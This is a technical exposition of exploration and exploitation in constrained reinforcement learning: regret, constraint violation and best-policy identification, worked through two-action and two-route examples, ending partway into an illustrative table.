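# Exploration and exploitation in constrained reinforcement learning: regret, constraint violation and best-policy identification

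## Constrained decision problems and three ways to score a learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act by trial and error. The program, or learner, observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new situation. It starts without information about which actions give high rewards or which situations they lead to. It has to divide its time between exploration, which means trying actions to learn about them, and exploitation, which means repeating the actions that have given the highest rewards so far.

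Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost to the usual reward and limits the average cost the learner may incur. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the example of driving, where the aim is to reach the destination while staying on the road, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding other cars. Such limits make exploration difficult because the learner cannot tell which actions have high costs until it has tried them.

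Researchers score such a learner by the total reward it loses while learning (regret), the total amount by which it exceeds the limit while learning (constraint violation), or only the quality of the single policy it returns at the end (best-policy identification). These scores can differ sharply. Under one common definition, a learner can have zero regret and zero violation yet exceed the limit in every second episode and finish with a policy unfit for use.

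### The model

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. The learner plays K successive episodes, each of which starts in the same state and lasts H steps. At each step h the learner is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It receives a reward r_h(s,a) and a cost c_h(s,a), both between 0 and 1, and moves to the next state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current step, state and action.

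A policy π is a rule that gives, for each step and state, the probability π_h(a|s) of each action. Write V_r(π) for the total reward that π earns in an episode on average, and V_c(π) for its average total cost. The problem is then

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b,

where b is the limit. Call the best permitted policy π* and its reward V*. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, state the problem in this form and assume that the learner knows the reward and cost functions, so that only the transition probabilities are unknown. Efroni and colleagues leave all three unknown. Many papers write the constraint the other way round, as a utility that must stay above a threshold. Taking one minus the utility as the cost at each step, and H minus the threshold as the limit, turns their version into this one. Where there are several constraints,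 each has its own limit, and the usual convention is to report the worst.

The limit b applies to the expected cost, so a policy with V_c(π) = b is permitted even though the cost of some episodes will exceed b by chance.

The smallest interesting case has one state and one step. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 1/2. A might represent running a machine at full power and B leaving it idle, with a limit on average wear. A policy is a single number p, the probability of playing A, and its expected reward and expected cost both equal p. The best permitted policy sets p = 1/2 and has expected reward V* = 1/2.

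### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without a constraint, anyone who knew the transition probabilities could compute a best policy by working backwards from the last step. In each state at that step, the policy takes the action with the highest reward. At each earlier step, it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected reward from later steps. This procedure, called dynamic programming or backward induction, always produces a policy that needs no randomness.

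With a cost limit, decisions in different states can no longer be made separately. Whether a high-cost action is allowed in one state depends on how much cost the policy expects to incur in all the others, including states that this episode will never reach. Efroni and colleagues point out that there may be no deterministic optimal policy.

The way round this is to stop choosing actions and choose visit probabilities instead. The occupancy measure of a policy is the table of numbers

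q_h(s,a) = probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h.

Reward and cost are both linear in this table: V_r(π) is the sum of q_h(s,a)·r_h(s,a) over all steps, states and actions, and V_c(π) is the same sum with c in place of r. A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when probability flows through it consistently, meaning that the chance of being in a state equals the chance of arriving there. The constrained problem therefore becomes a linear programme:

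maximise Σ q_h(s,a) r_h(s,a)

subject to Σ q_h(s,a) c_h(s,a) ≤ b,

Σ_a q_h(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P_{h−1}(s|s′,a′) q_{h−1}(s′,a′) for every state s and every step h from 2 to H,

Σ_a q_1(s,a) = 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state,

q_h(s,a) ≥ 0.

This has SAH unknowns, and standard software solves it when S is moderate. Dividing q_h(s,a) by the sum of q_h(s,·) over all actions gives the policy π_h(a|s).

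The geometry explains the randomising. Drop the cost line, and the permitted tables form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner. The cost limit then slices through the solid and creates new corners part of the way along old edges, where the policy is a blend of two deterministic ones. In the two-action case the solid is just a line segment from "always A" to "always B", and the limit cuts it in the middle. Neither end will do, since always A is over the limit and always B earns nothing. (In larger problems a theorem limits how many decisions need such a blend, and some identification methods depend on it.)

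### A price on cost

A linear programme over every state becomes expensive when there are many states, and most practical algorithms take another route. They charge the learner a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost and fold the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − b).

For any fixed λ this is an ordinary problem with reward r − λc, and backward induction works again. CMDPs also have a property called strong duality, which Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, take as the justification for the whole approach:

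V* = max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ) = min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ).

So there is a best price λ*, the Lagrange multiplier, at which the unconstrained problem has the same value as the constrained one.

Knowing the best multiplier λ is not enough to find a policy that meets the limit. In the two-action case, L equals (1 − λ)p + λ/2, so the best response is always A if λ is below 1 and always B if it is above 1. The best λ is exactly 1, where the learner is indifferent between all values of p, including those that break the limit. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing a CMDP with the unconstrained problem at a fixed λ, and the two-action case is the simplest example of how they differ. An algorithm that raises λ after each overrun and lowers it after each underrun is therefore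 likely to keep λ near 1 while its policy flips between A and B.

How high can the price go? That depends on how much room there is below the limit. The Slater gap is

ζ = b − min over π of V_c(π),

the distance between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. Suppose ζ is positive, and let π_safe be that safest policy. At the price λ* no policy has a Lagrangian value above V*, so in particular V_r(π_safe) + λ* ζ ≤ V*. Rearranging gives

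λ* ≤ (V* − V_r(π_safe)) / ζ ≤ H/ζ.

In the two-action case ζ is 1/2, so the middle expression is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1 and the first bound is exact. The cruder bound H/ζ gives 2. Algorithms use the cruder bound to limit the range in which they search for the Lagrange multiplier, which is one reason the Slater gap appears in so many of their guarantees. When the gap is small, violating the constraint slightly may increase the reward a lot, and the multiplier has to be large to outweigh that gain.

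### Regret and violation, weak and strong

Let π_k be the policy that the learner plays in episode k. The weak scores are plain sums over the K episodes:

weak regret = Σ_k (V* − V_r(π_k)),

weak violation = Σ_k (V_c(π_k) − b).

The strong scores count only the positive part of each term, where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

strong regret = Σ_k [V* − V_r(π_k)]₊,

strong violation = Σ_k [V_c(π_k) − b]₊.

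In a good result, the score grows more slowly than K, so the loss per episode tends to zero. The usual target is growth like √K. Papers differ in where they take the positive part. Liu and colleagues, for instance, take it after summing the violations, so an episode that satisfies the constraint with room to spare can still offset one that violates it.

The distinction is unnecessary in unconstrained problems because no policy earns more than the optimal one, so every term of the regret is at least zero. Under a constraint, V* is only the best reward among permitted policies, so a policy that breaks the limit can earn more, which makes its term in the regret negative. For example, always playing A earns 1 per episode while the best permitted policy earns 1/2, so each episode adds −1/2 to the regret.

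Strong duality puts a floor under this. Since no policy has a Lagrangian value above V* at the price λ*, every policy satisfies V_r(π) ≤ V* + λ* (V_c(π) − b). Summed over episodes, this becomes

weak regret ≥ −λ* × weak violation.

A learner can therefore beat the benchmark only by violating the constraint, and it gains at most λ* per unit of violation. Always playing A meets this bound exactly, gaining 1/2 for a violation of 1/2. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) relies on an approximate version of this inequality for a single continuing run without episodes. Its analysis bounds a sum of regret and a penalty on violation. The inequality ensures that a very negative regret cannot offset a large violation in that sum when the penalty per unit of violation exceeds λ*.

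Negative regret also occurs in simulations. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard primal-dual algorithm on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, in which actions with higher rewards tended to have higher costs. The algorithm's weak regret could drop below zero because its policies, averaged over episodes, earned more reward than the best permitted policy and exceeded the cost limit.

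Here is how four simple learners score in the two-action case, with K even.

| Learner | Weak regret | Weak violation | Strong regret | Strong violation | Policy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates A and B | 0 | 0 | K/4 | K/4 | over the limit by 1/2, or short of V* by 1/2 |
| Always A | −K/2 | K/2 | 0 | K/2 | over the limit by 1/2 |
| Always B | K/2 | −K/2 | K/2 | 0 | short of V* by 1/2 |
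| Fair coin in every episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | optimal |

In each A episode, the alternating learner is 1/2 over the limit and 1/2 ahead on reward. In each B episode, it is 1/2 under the limit and 1/2 behind on reward. These differences cancel, so both weak scores are zero. Each strong score gains 1/2 every second episode and reaches K/4 after K episodes. A bound on a strong score is always a bound on the matching weak score, but this learner shows that a strong score can grow linearly in K even when the weak score is zero.

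"Always A" has a strong regret of zero, so even strong regret means nothing without the violation next to it.

A bound on strong violation limits the number of bad episodes. If the strong violation is at most R, then at most R/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With a million episodes (K), R around √K and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 episodes, or 1%, ignoring constants. Weak violation can be zero even when half the episodes exceed the limit by that much.

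Whether this matters depends on what the cost represents. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, mention power grids, where repeated overloads build up mechanical and thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Low costs on later days don't undo either kind of damage. Other costs do pool across episodes. If the cost is fuel or money from a shared account, underspending on Tuesday offsets overspending on Monday. In that case the weak score is the right one, and the strong score penalises harmless variation.

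No score in the table, including the strong ones, controls the cost of an individual episode. The alternating learner and the fair coin both play A in about half of all episodes, so they produce roughly the same number of costly episodes. Their strong scores differ because these are computed from the policy before the coin lands. This matters less in long episodes where cost builds up in many small and fairly independent amounts, because the cost incurred then tends to be close to its expectation, and an episode that is over the limit in expectation is usually over it in fact.

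A learner with no prior knowledge also cannot expect a strong violation of zero because, as Müller and colleagues note in the 2024 paper, it cannot find out that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. Methods that avoid violations from the first episode start from a policy already known to be safe.

### Judging the policy at the end

In best-policy identification, nothing that happens during learning counts except how long it takes. The learner runs for some number of episodes, stops and returns one policy π. The guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, π is within ε of optimal. The number of episodes needed is the sample complexity. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the PAC guarantee as its central criterion.

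Under a constraint, a policy must meet two conditions to be "within ε of optimal", and the second has two versions. Liu and colleagues define them as follows.

Relaxed feasibility: V_r(π) ≥ V* − ε and V_c(π) ≤ b + ε.

Strict feasibility: V_r(π) ≥ V* − ε and V_c(π) ≤ b.

In the two-action case, the relaxed version accepts any p between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, and the strict version accepts only the lower half of that range. Because estimation errors fall on both sides, a learner that aims at exactly 1/2 will often end up slightly above it and fail the strict version. To be safe, it has to aim lower and give up some reward.

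The reward lost by tightening the limit depends on the Slater gap ζ. Suppose the learner tightens the limit from b to b − Δ, with Δ no larger than ζ. A policy that follows π_safe with probability Δ/ζ and π* otherwise meets the tighter limit and loses at most H·Δ/ζ in reward compared with π*. The best policy under the tighter limit therefore loses no more than that. When ζ is small, even a small margin Δ can cause a large loss of reward.

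### From regret to a returned policy

Online-to-batch conversion links the two kinds of guarantee. A learner with low regret has played good policies on average, so one can stop it and return their average.

The object to return is a mixture policy: store all K policies, draw one at random at the start of each episode and follow it until the episode ends. Call it π_mix. Its expected reward and cost are exactly the averages of the stored ones, which gives

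V* − V_r(π_mix) = weak regret / K,

V_c(π_mix) − b = weak violation / K.

If the weak regret is at most √(CK) for some constant C, the mixture is within √(C/K) of optimal, and this gap falls to ε once K reaches C/ε². The same calculation applies to the violation. Weak bounds of order √K on both regret and violation are therefore enough for identification under relaxed feasibility, even if the learner overshoots and undershoots, because the mixture averages out these errors.

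*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound for the unconstrained problem whose leading term has C = SAH³, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, C is 40,000 and C/ε² is four million episodes. The bound also has a second term, S²AH³, which does not grow with K and is larger than the first until K reaches about S³AH³. For these sizes that is also four million episodes, so the estimate C/ε² is only starting to apply at that point.

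A small increase in the regret exponent can greatly increase the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that, in general, a regret of f·K^(1−α) gives an ε-optimal policy after about (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes. With f = 1 and ε = 0.1, a regret of √K needs about 100 episodes and a regret of K^(5/6) needs about a million.

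The original argument for this conversion differed slightly, in a way that matters once there is a constraint. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, worked without constraints and returned a single policy, drawn once at random from those played. Without constraints, no policy beats the optimum, so every shortfall is at least zero, and by Markov's inequality at most a third of the policies can fall short by more than three times the average. A single draw therefore stays within three times the average shortfall with probability at least 2/3. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes how to raise that probability to 1 − δ by repeating the experiment about 3 log(1/δ) times, estimating the reward of each policy drawn, and keeping the best.

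This argument fails when there is a constraint and the bounds are only weak. The shortfalls can be positive or negative, so they can cancel, and a small average does not show that a typical policy is good. The alternating learner averages exactly zero on both scores, but each of its policies either exceeds the limit by 1/2 or falls short on reward by 1/2. A random draw from its policies therefore always gives a bad one, however many times the draw is repeated.

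Bounds on strong regret and strong violation make it possible to use a single randomly drawn policy. If both quantities are at most √(CK), their averages over the K episodes are at most √(C/K). At most a sixth of the policies can then fall short of the optimal reward by more than 6√(C/K), and at most a sixth can exceed the cost limit by more than that. A random draw therefore avoids both problems with probability at least 2/3, and the same repeat-and-test procedure can be applied, provided the test measures cost as well as reward.

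### A mixture is not one policy

Using the mixture is fine in the two-action case, because drawing "always A" or "always B" afresh for each one-step episode is the same as tossing the fair coin.

Mixtures become a problem in longer episodes. Suppose an episode repeats the same choice 100 times, with a cost limit of 50. The mixture of "always A" and "always B" has an expected cost of 50, but every episode costs either 100 or 0. A policy that tosses a coin at each step has the same expected cost, but most of its episodes cost between 40 and 60. The two have identical values in the CMDP, though few people responsible for a real system would regard them as equivalent. The mixture also requires storing every policy it might draw.

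In principle, one can turn a mixture into a single policy with the same expected reward and cost by averaging the occupancy measures of the stored policies and recovering the policy by division as before. The average is a valid occupancy measure because the permitted set is convex. In the 100-step case, this produces the coin toss at each step. However, the method requires the transition probabilities, which the learner can only estimate. Averaging the action probabilities directly does not work in general. For example, if one stored policy always goes to state L and plays A there, while another never visits L but would play B there, an equal mixture of the two only ever plays A in L, whereas the policy with averaged probabilities plays B there half the time.

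An alternative is to return the last iterate, the policy that the learner holds when it stops. Tran and colleagues argue that this is the natural object of study, since a robot in use runs one policy, not an average of everything it tried in training. The alternating learner's last policy is unsatisfactory whenever it stops. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if the shortfall and the overrun of π_k itself both tend to zero as k grows. Their averages then tend to zero too, so both strong scores grow more slowly than K. The converse is false. Take a learner that tosses the fair coin except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it plays A. Its strong violation is about √K/2, which meets the usual target of order √K, but if it stops at episode 10,000 it returns a policy that is 1/2 over the limit. Zuo and colleagues list three published algorithms that have strong regret and strong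 violation of order √K but no guarantee for the last policy.

Still, the last iterate is more a convenience than a necessity. A learner that does well on the strong scores can draw one of its policies and test it, though this takes extra episodes.

A policy-identification guarantee can also be converted into a regret bound, though a weaker one. A learner that can identify an ε-optimal policy in C/ε² episodes can do so first and then play that policy for the rest of its K episodes. Each search episode adds at most H to the regret, and each later episode adds at most ε, so the regret is at most HC/ε² + εK. With the best choice of ε, this bound grows like K^(2/3), which agrees with the formula that Jin and colleagues give and is worse than √K. Under relaxed feasibility, the same sum bounds the strong violation. The bound is weaker because the learner explores during the search phase without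 regard for the regret or violation this adds.

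## A two-route example: why low regret can delay finding the best policy

Online-to-batch conversion turns a learner with low regret into one that returns a good policy. However, research on problems without a cost limit shows that, in general, no single algorithm can be as good as possible at both keeping regret low and returning a good policy. A learner keeps its regret low by avoiding actions that look poor, but sometimes trying those actions is the fastest way to learn which policy is best.

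### Recommending an arm after a trial

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which has one state and one step. An episode consists of pulling one of A arms and receiving a random reward. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies a learner that pulls arms K times and then recommends one. The simple regret is the gap between the mean reward of the best arm and that of the recommended arm. The cumulative regret is, as usual, the sum of these gaps for the arms pulled over the K pulls. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, patients receive the inferior treatments, so the cumulative regret matters. A company testing several skin cream formulas before it sells one has reason to care only about the simple regret.

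Their main theorem links the two. Suppose that on every bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1, the learner's expected cumulative regret grows no faster than some function f(K), up to a constant. Now take any three or more such arms with different success probabilities, none equal to 1. For at least one ordering of these arms,

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · exp(−D·f(K)),

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The slower the regret grows, the larger this lower bound becomes. (The theorem has to allow reordering because a learner that always pulls the first arm has no regret at all when the first arm happens to be best.)

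The proof considers an unlucky run in which the best arm and the worst arm have both returned a reward of 0 on every pull so far. The learner then can't tell the two arms apart from the data. Swapping them beforehand would have produced the same data, so in at least one of the two arrangements the learner recommends the best arm with probability at most 1/2. If the best arm succeeds with probability 1/2, ten zeros in a row have a chance of about one in a thousand, and each further pull halves it. But a learner with low regret soon stops pulling an arm that gives no reward, so the unlucky run only has to last a few pulls. The number of those pulls is at most proportional to the regret, which is why the regret appears in the exponent.

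Good bandit algorithms have regret of order log K. One example is UCB (upper confidence bound), which always pulls the arm with the highest plausible mean. With f(K) = log K, the lower bound becomes a power of 1/K. Pulling all arms equally often gives cumulative regret proportional to K, but its simple regret shrinks exponentially. When K is a multiple of A, the simple regret is at most the sum of Δ_i·exp(−Δ_i²K/A) over the inferior arms, where Δ_i is the gap of arm i.

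Equal sampling's exponential rate can take many pulls to become an advantage. With many arms, equal sampling uses most of its pulls on bad arms, while UCB soon concentrates on the few good ones. In simulations with 20 arms, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB gave better recommendations at moderate values of K, the number of pulls. Equal sampling did not overtake UCB in the range they plotted, and they note that for large K the simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent. They interpret their theorem as a statement about the limit of large K. If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, both methods have a worst-case simple regret of order 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors.

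### Two routes to the same state

A bandit learner can pull any arm whenever it likes. In a problem with several steps, the learner has to reach a state before it can try anything there, and this makes the conflict sharper. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022), in *Beyond No Regret*, illustrate it with an episode of two steps. In the starting state s0 there are two actions:

- The good action has reward 1. It leads to state s1 with probability 1 − p and to state s2 with probability p.
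- The poor action has reward 0 and always leads to s2.

In both s1 and s2, the learner then chooses between an action with mean reward 0.5 + Δ and one with mean reward 0.5. (The original allows a different Δ in each state.) The best policy takes the good first action and then the better action in whichever state it reaches, so the learner must identify the better action in s2 as well as in s1 to find this policy.

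Telling two actions apart when their means differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² tries, times log(1/δ) for confidence 1 − δ. A learner that deliberately goes to s2 gets one try per episode, so it needs about 1/Δ² episodes. A learner that minimises regret mostly takes the good first action, because the poor one loses a unit of reward. It reaches s2 in only a fraction p of its episodes, so it needs about 1/(pΔ²) of them. With p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, the first learner needs 100 episodes and the second needs 10,000, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Better data analysis can't remove this delay, because the second learner lacks the necessary observations from s2.

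The formal theorem defines a low-regret learner as one with expected regret of at most C₁K^α + C₂. Each use of the poor first action visits s2 and adds about 1 to the regret, so such a learner may use it up to C₁K^α + C₂ times. The lower bound of order 1/(pΔ²) therefore holds only if log(1/δ)/Δ² is large compared with C₂ and, for regret of order √K, with C₁²/p. Here 1/Δ² is 100 and C₁²/p is 100·C₁², so the condition fails for moderate δ unless C₁ is well below 1.

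Solving pK + C₁√K = 100 for K gives the earliest point at which a learner could have its 100 visits if it used its whole regret allowance on the poor action. For C₁ = 1, K is about 3,800 episodes. For C₁ = 7, which is roughly √(SAH³) for this problem and so matches the leading term of the unconstrained bound by Chen and colleagues, K is about 200. The figure of 10,000 therefore describes a learner that gives up the poor action early, as optimistic algorithms can be expected to do when the loss is so obvious, but not every learner with a √K guarantee. The theorem implies a much longer delay if Δ is 0.01. Direct exploration then needs about 10,000 episodes, while a learner with C₁ = 7 needs at least 500,000 even if it uses its whole allowance to visit s2.

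### Moca: exploring on purpose

Wagenmaker and colleagues designed an algorithm, Moca (short for Monte Carlo action elimination), that explores without regard for the reward it earns on the way. It treats each state at each step as a small bandit and works backwards:

1. It estimates how reachable each state is, meaning the highest probability with which any policy can get there, and drops states that are too hard to reach to affect the result.
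2. At the last step H, it tries the available actions in each remaining state and eliminates those that are clearly worse than the best.
3. At step H − 1, it tries an action and then follows the choices it has already made for step H. The total reward it collects is an unbiased estimate of that action's value, so it needs no model of the transitions for this.
4. It continues in this way to the first step, repeating the whole procedure with a finer tolerance until one action is left everywhere or the tolerance reaches the target.

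Moca still has to reach these states. Its subroutine Learn2Explore replaces the real reward with an artificial one, which is 1 for every state-action pair that still needs visits and 0 for the rest. It then runs EULER, an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm, on the artificial reward. Once a pair has enough visits, its reward drops to 0 and EULER restarts. In the two-route problem, a reward of 1 in s2 makes the formerly poor first action the best one. Moca thus uses a low-regret algorithm, and it explores well because it changes the reward.

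The theorem bounds the number of episodes by a quantity that depends on the particular problem. If every state has a single best action and ε is small enough, the leading term is, up to factors of H and logarithms, log(1/δ) times

C* = Σ_h min over π of max over s of [ 1/q_h(s) · Σ_a 1/Δ_h(s,a)² ].

Here q_h(s) is the probability that policy π visits state s at step h, Δ_h(s,a) is the value lost by taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards, and the inner sum is over the suboptimal actions. The bracket is the number of episodes π would need to identify the best action in state s, and the minimum selects the policy whose slowest state needs the fewest episodes. In the two-route problem, a policy that chooses its first action by flipping a fair coin visits s1 and s2 about equally often. With Δ = 0.1, this gives C* ≈ 200 for any p. Using the visit probabilities of a learner that always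 takes the good first action gives 10,000 instead.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Moca stops within its bound and returns an ε-optimal policy, or the exactly optimal one in the case just described. Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that, for certain families of problems, no algorithm for exact identification can improve on C*·log(1/δ) by more than factors of H.

The bound also has a second term, for the episodes spent learning to navigate, and this term dominates on small problems. A single call of Learn2Explore takes a number of episodes of order S³A²H⁴, times powers of logarithms. With three states, two actions and two steps, S³A²H⁴ is already 1,728, so the example's figure of 100 episodes applies to an explorer that knows from the start how to reach s2. Moca's advantage appears when p or Δ is small enough for the leading term to exceed the second.

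Later work has tried to find the minimum number of episodes each problem requires. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound for any ε and shows that *PEDEL*, an algorithm that eliminates whole policies instead of actions, matches it up to factors of H and an added term of order 1/ε². However, PEDEL has to list all A^(SH) deterministic policies. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) avoids this with an algorithm called PIPS. PIPS computes the best policy for its current estimate of the problem, then draws random alternative problems that fit the data until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal. It uses this "challenger" to guide the next round of exploration. PIPS needs only about S²AH operations per episode and reaches the smallest possible number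 of episodes in the limit of very small δ. The guarantee covers exact identification and assumes a single optimal policy and normally distributed rewards.

### How much the delay matters

In the worst case, keeping regret low does not conflict with finding a good policy quickly. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) points out that algorithms that explore optimistically, as regret minimisers do, find an ε-optimal policy in about SAH³·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, which is the best possible guarantee over all problems of a given size. The conflict concerns instance-dependent rates, meaning how much faster a learner can be when the problem is easier than the worst case.

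The problem in the two-route example also matters less to a user who can accept a small error. A wrong action in s2 loses Δ = 0.1, but the best policy visits s2 in only one episode out of a hundred, so the loss in value is pΔ = 0.001. For a target of ε = 0.01, the learner doesn't need to learn anything about s2, because even with no observations from s2 it could lose at most p × 1 = 0.01 there.

The better action in s2 matters only when ε is below pΔ. In that case 1/(pΔ²) is less than 1/(εΔ), which is less than 1/ε². With ε just under 0.001, the worst-case rate gives about a million episodes, before multiplying by SAH³. The "slow" learner needs far fewer, about 10,000, and is slow only compared with an explorer that exploits the structure of this particular problem.

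At ε = 0.01, the example even shows a weakness in Moca. The poor first action reaches s2 with certainty, so Moca treats s2 as highly reachable and learns the better action there anyway. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge this kind of weakness, in that their algorithm learns good actions in states that only bad policies visit. They suggest weighting each state by how often near-optimal policies visit it, but leave this to future work.

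The paper also gives a second example that does not depend on exact identification. The good first action now leads to one of S states, the i-th with probability proportional to 2^(−i), and for each of these states there is a poor first action that leads straight to it. For small enough ε, a low-regret learner needs at least on the order of S·log(1/δ)/ε episodes, whereas Moca needs a number that is polynomial in S and does not grow as ε shrinks. The difference is exponential in S at ε = 2^(−S), but with 40 states that ε is about one in a trillion. With the same 40 states and ε = 0.01, S/ε is only 4,000.

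Tirinzoni and colleagues asked how well an optimistic algorithm can do on an easy problem. They analysed BPI-UCRL, which plays the policy with the highest plausible value and stops when its upper and lower bounds on the optimal value are within ε of each other. Their bound on the number of episodes it needs contains a term 1/p_min for each state-action pair, where p_min is the smallest positive probability with which any deterministic policy reaches that pair. For s2 this probability is p, which gives 1/(pΔ²) again. They conjecture that optimism cannot avoid this dependence in the worst case. When transitions are deterministic, p_min is 1 for every reachable pair, and they show that optimism is then close to the best possible. The delay in the two-route problem therefore comes from chance, because the best policy must include the right action for a state it rarely reaches. If p were 0, the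 policy would never reach s2, and there would be nothing to learn there.

Their bound for BPI-UCRL is smaller than the one for Moca on some problems and larger on others. They also show that a regret bound tailored to one problem cannot simply be plugged into the online-to-batch formula, because in one problem they construct, the formula gives fewer episodes than any correct identification algorithm needs.

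### The same conflict without transitions

Low regret can delay finding the best policy even when no state is hard to reach. In each round of a contextual bandit, the learner sees a random context, picks an action and receives a reward. Its action does not affect the next context. In *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Li, Ratliff and colleagues (2022) construct a case with m equally likely contexts, two actions and m candidate policies. Policy i plays action 1 in context i and action 0 in all others. Policy 1 is the best because the mean reward is Δ when the action matches policy 1's choice and 0 otherwise.

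To rule out policy i, the learner must check that action 1 is worse in context i, which takes about 1/Δ² tries. Ruling out all m policies therefore takes about m/Δ² wrong actions, which add up to a regret of about m/Δ. An explorer that picks actions at random completes these tries in on the order of m/Δ² rounds. A learner that must keep its regret over T rounds below √(αT), up to a constant, can't complete them until √(αT) reaches m/Δ, so T must be at least on the order of m²/(αΔ²).

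The theorem makes this rough argument exact. For a learner with the best worst-case regret, α is log m. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.1, it needs about m²/log m rounds, while the algorithm of Li and colleagues needs about m·log m. For m = 1,000, that is roughly 145,000 rounds and 7,000 rounds, ignoring constants. So no algorithm can both have the best worst-case regret and identify the best policy as fast as each problem permits.

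The objection about small errors applies here too. Every other policy in the class falls short of the best by only 2Δ/m, or 0.002 for m = 1,000, so someone who accepts ε = 0.01 could return any of them without collecting data. Both examples concern users who want exactly the best policy, or one very close to it.

A similar gap exists in linear MDPs, where the rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) shows that low-regret algorithms can be worse than PEDEL by at least a factor of d.

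### Finding the best arm with the least regret

Instead of asking for the fastest identification, one can ask for the cheapest. Yang, Tan and Jin (2024), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, require a bandit learner to find the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ and measure the cumulative regret up to the moment it stops. In a clinical trial this counts the harm to the participants instead of their number. As δ tends to 0, the regret of any such learner is at least log(1/δ) times

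I* = Σ_i Δ_i / kl(μ_i, μ₁),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms, μ₁ is the mean of the best arm, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly samples from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. The same constant I* governs ordinary regret minimisation, where the minimum regret over T pulls grows like I*·log T.

Reaching this minimum takes extra time. A learner with the least possible regret pulls inferior arm i only about log(1/δ)/kl(μ_i, μ₁) times, just enough to distinguish it from an arm whose mean is known to be exactly μ₁. But μ₁ has to be estimated, and making the estimate accurate enough requires pulling the best arm more often than any fixed multiple of log(1/δ). These pulls add no regret, but they delay stopping. Yang and colleagues prove that every learner with asymptotically minimal regret has a stopping time that grows faster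 than log(1/δ), whereas a learner that only minimises the number of pulls can stop after a fixed multiple of log(1/δ).

The extra time can be small. Double KL-UCB selects a leading arm as a regret minimiser would, and a challenger from the other arms using a wider confidence bound. It pulls the challenger with probability 1/log log(1/δ), capped at one half, and otherwise pulls the leader. It achieves the minimal regret in the limit, and its stopping time exceeds log(1/δ) by a factor that grows more slowly than (log log(1/δ))², which is about 7 when δ is one in a million. Running a standard regret minimiser until there is enough data to identify the best arm would take on the order of 1/δ pulls, or a million.

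Finding the best option faster can also increase regret. With two arms that succeed with probability 0.99 and 0.01, the fastest method pulls both equally often, and its regret is about 3.5 times the minimum. This ratio grows without limit as the two probabilities approach 1 and 0. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) treats the two aims as a trade-off with a Pareto frontier, the set of methods that cannot improve on one aim without doing worse on the other.

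The two-route problem has the same structure. Always taking the good first action adds no regret at the first step, but it leads to s2 in only about one episode in 100, so collecting 100 observations from s2 takes about 10,000 episodes. Going to s2 directly collects them in 100 episodes but adds a regret of about 100.

### Adding a cost limit

None of these results involves a cost limit. The following illustration, which is not from the papers above, adds one to the two-route problem. The poor first action now loses 0.5 in reward over the whole episode and has a cost of 1. All other actions have zero cost, and the expected cost per episode may be at most b = 0.1. As before, p is 0.01 and the learner needs 100 visits to s2. Suppose it takes the poor first action with a fixed probability x in every episode until it has made those visits. In each of these episodes, it reaches s2 with probability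 x + (1 − x)p.

| Probability x of the poor action | Chance of reaching s2 | Episodes needed | Regret from first action | Strong violation | Episodes with cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
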